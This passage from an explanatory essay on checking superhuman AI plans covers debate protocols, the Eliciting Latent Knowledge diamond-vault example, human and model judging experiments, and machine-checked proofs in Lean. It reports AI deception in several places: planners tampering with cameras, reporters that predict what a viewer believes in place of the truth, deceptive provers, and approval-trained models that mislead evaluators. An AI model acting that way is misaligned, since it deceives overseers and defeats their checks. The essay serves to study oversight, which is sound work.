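Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover has to guess which estimate to challenge and will probably pick one for a true claim, which is off by only 0.1. If it hides its mistake again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's reward similarly small without needing much more computing power than the prover.

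An honest prover needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. The number ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such doubts. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A delivery plan with ten legs that must all go right has a ρ of 10, because ten 1 per cent doubts can add up to a 10 per cent doubt about the whole plan. If the plan can survive any four legs going wrong, it fails only when at least five do, and ρ falls to 2.

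The method tends to reject fragile arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but a planner that outperforms people by using every spare minute might often produce fragile plans. The method also requires each claim to split into only a few smaller ones, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims. With ten, that factor is about a billion.

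An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined ρ using the wrong kind of probability. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### An explainer trained on approval

Debate helps a judge when the systems can point to something that settles the dispute, such as the label on a parcel. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what happens when the evidence is misleading. An AI model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering, because it needs this to predict the images, even though nothing in the images shows it.

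"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a planner that operates a vault protecting a diamond. The designers add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions about what is happening, and train it on cases where people know the right answer. A reporter that translates the model's information into words would do as well in that training as one that predicts what a person watching the vault's camera feed would believe.

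| What happens | What a viewer would believe | Reporter that translates | Reporter that predicts the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which people can't label correctly because the picture misleads them too. Rewarding answers that people approve of would therefore favour the wrong reporter. According to *Introduction to inaccessible information*, this becomes a general problem for explanations when people can neither check an explanation directly nor build a trusted model to check it for them.

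Christiano and colleagues looked for ways each possible repair could fail. More cameras make tampering harder but don't remove the problem. Better-informed people could label more of the difficult cases, but the reporter could learn to predict what those people would believe. The designers could favour simpler reporters, in the hope that predicting a person is more complicated than translating. But translation might be the more complicated task if the model's picture of the world is very unlike a human one. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The centre later offered prizes for new strategies. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

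These counterexamples show what could go wrong in the worst case, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary training produces the wrong reporter. They matter for planning systems because the effects of a plan that people most need to hear about may be the ones they can't see themselves.

### How well people judge

Researchers have few ways to test whether people can check a planner far better than themselves, so they often limit the judge's information rather than its ability. In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, argued for different labels and revealed six pixels between them. The judge saw only those pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the debating programs chose them. Accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest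 program didn't have to commit to a label beforehand, which suggests that planners should state their claims before anyone challenges them.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2023. The judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, with help from debaters who had. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after talking to a single adviser who might be lying. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters on the same kind of task. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48 to 76 per cent.

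These are large gains, but the debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This gave the judges a way to settle disputes, as the label did in the parcel example. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge hadn't seen the text, but results were mixed in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge had all the information and only lacked ability. A superhuman planner's advantage would often be greater ability, so the mixed results are probably more relevant.

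Other researchers have trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. People with limited time then made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as they had with a less heavily trained model. The researchers then trained a small verifier alongside a prover that wrote both helpful solutions, which were correct and which the verifier should accept, and deceptive ones, which were wrong and meant to fool it. As training continued, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at catching the deceptive ones. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely to be correct.

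This is good evidence that training can make solutions easier for people to check, and that the same training can produce more convincing mistakes. The verifier also needed known answers in order to learn, and a planner that is better than any person will often work on problems whose answers nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list other studies in which a model has to prove to a verifier that its output is correct, the most recent by Hammond and Adam-Day in 2025.

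In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave language models ordinary training on human feedback, which rewarded approval alone. They then asked people to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks within three to ten minutes. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. Some programs passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. The models are now old and the judges had little time, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. But the experiment shows that ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive, can make work harder to check.

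### Proofs by machine

Mathematics is the most favourable case for checking work that people could not have done. Lean, a proof assistant, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician has to trust a small part of Lean and check that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should, but doesn't have to trust the proof's author or read the proof.

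In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that some AI systems could formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human help. In May, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written its proofs in Lean. By August, an OpenAI model had solved a batch of well-known open problems, as Aaronson described in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their field should respond. One of their five working groups dealt with proofs in formal languages such as Lean, according to Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026).

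Knowing that such a proof is correct is different from understanding it. *Even more on AI and math* describes an open problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed to solve for the researcher who had posed it. A colleague, the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell, who doesn't work in that specific area, later suggested that the model start by trying to prove the problem NP-hard. He got a proof on his first attempt, after the model had run for nearly an hour. The researcher then tried to understand the proof and regretted that it was more than seven pages long. Reading a proof like that carefully can easily take longer than the model took to write it.

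Proofs written by people can take just as long to understand. One of OpenAI's August results concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement must win many games at once. Henry Yuen, who spent a couple of years on such theorems as a graduate student, recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* many days and nights of trying to understand an earlier theorem on the subject by Ran Raz. A specialist may eventually understand a machine's proof by studying it in the same way. These are individual accounts, though, and don't show how much of this year's mathematics specialists have understood.

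Whether this matters depends on the reader. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody understands leaves much of the work undone. Someone who only wants to use the theorem can rely on Lean's check of the proof, just as the wholesaler can use a sound schedule without knowing why it is good.

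### Plans without a proof checker

Lean doesn't need facts about the outside world, but a program that checks plans does. Like the certificate for the road map, its result is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model wrongly showed the loading bay as open all day, the program would accept the 12:20 delivery.

People also have to tell the checker what counts as success. The statement of a theorem is often short enough for an expert to read closely, even when the proof is enormous. The goal "Everything arrives by 5 p.m." is just as short, but a plan to improve a city's health care would need a definition of success that covered everything people care about. Yudkowsky's example of the overwritten music shows how easily such a definition could omit something.

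When people can't check a plan by examining it, they can sometimes test it on a small scale. A hospital can use a new schedule in one ward for a month and stop if patients wait longer. The trial won't show what happens when every ward competes for the same nurses, or what happens to patients ten years later. Two AI systems could debate those effects in advance, but the dispute might come down to two conflicting forecasts, with no fact the judge could check to decide between them.
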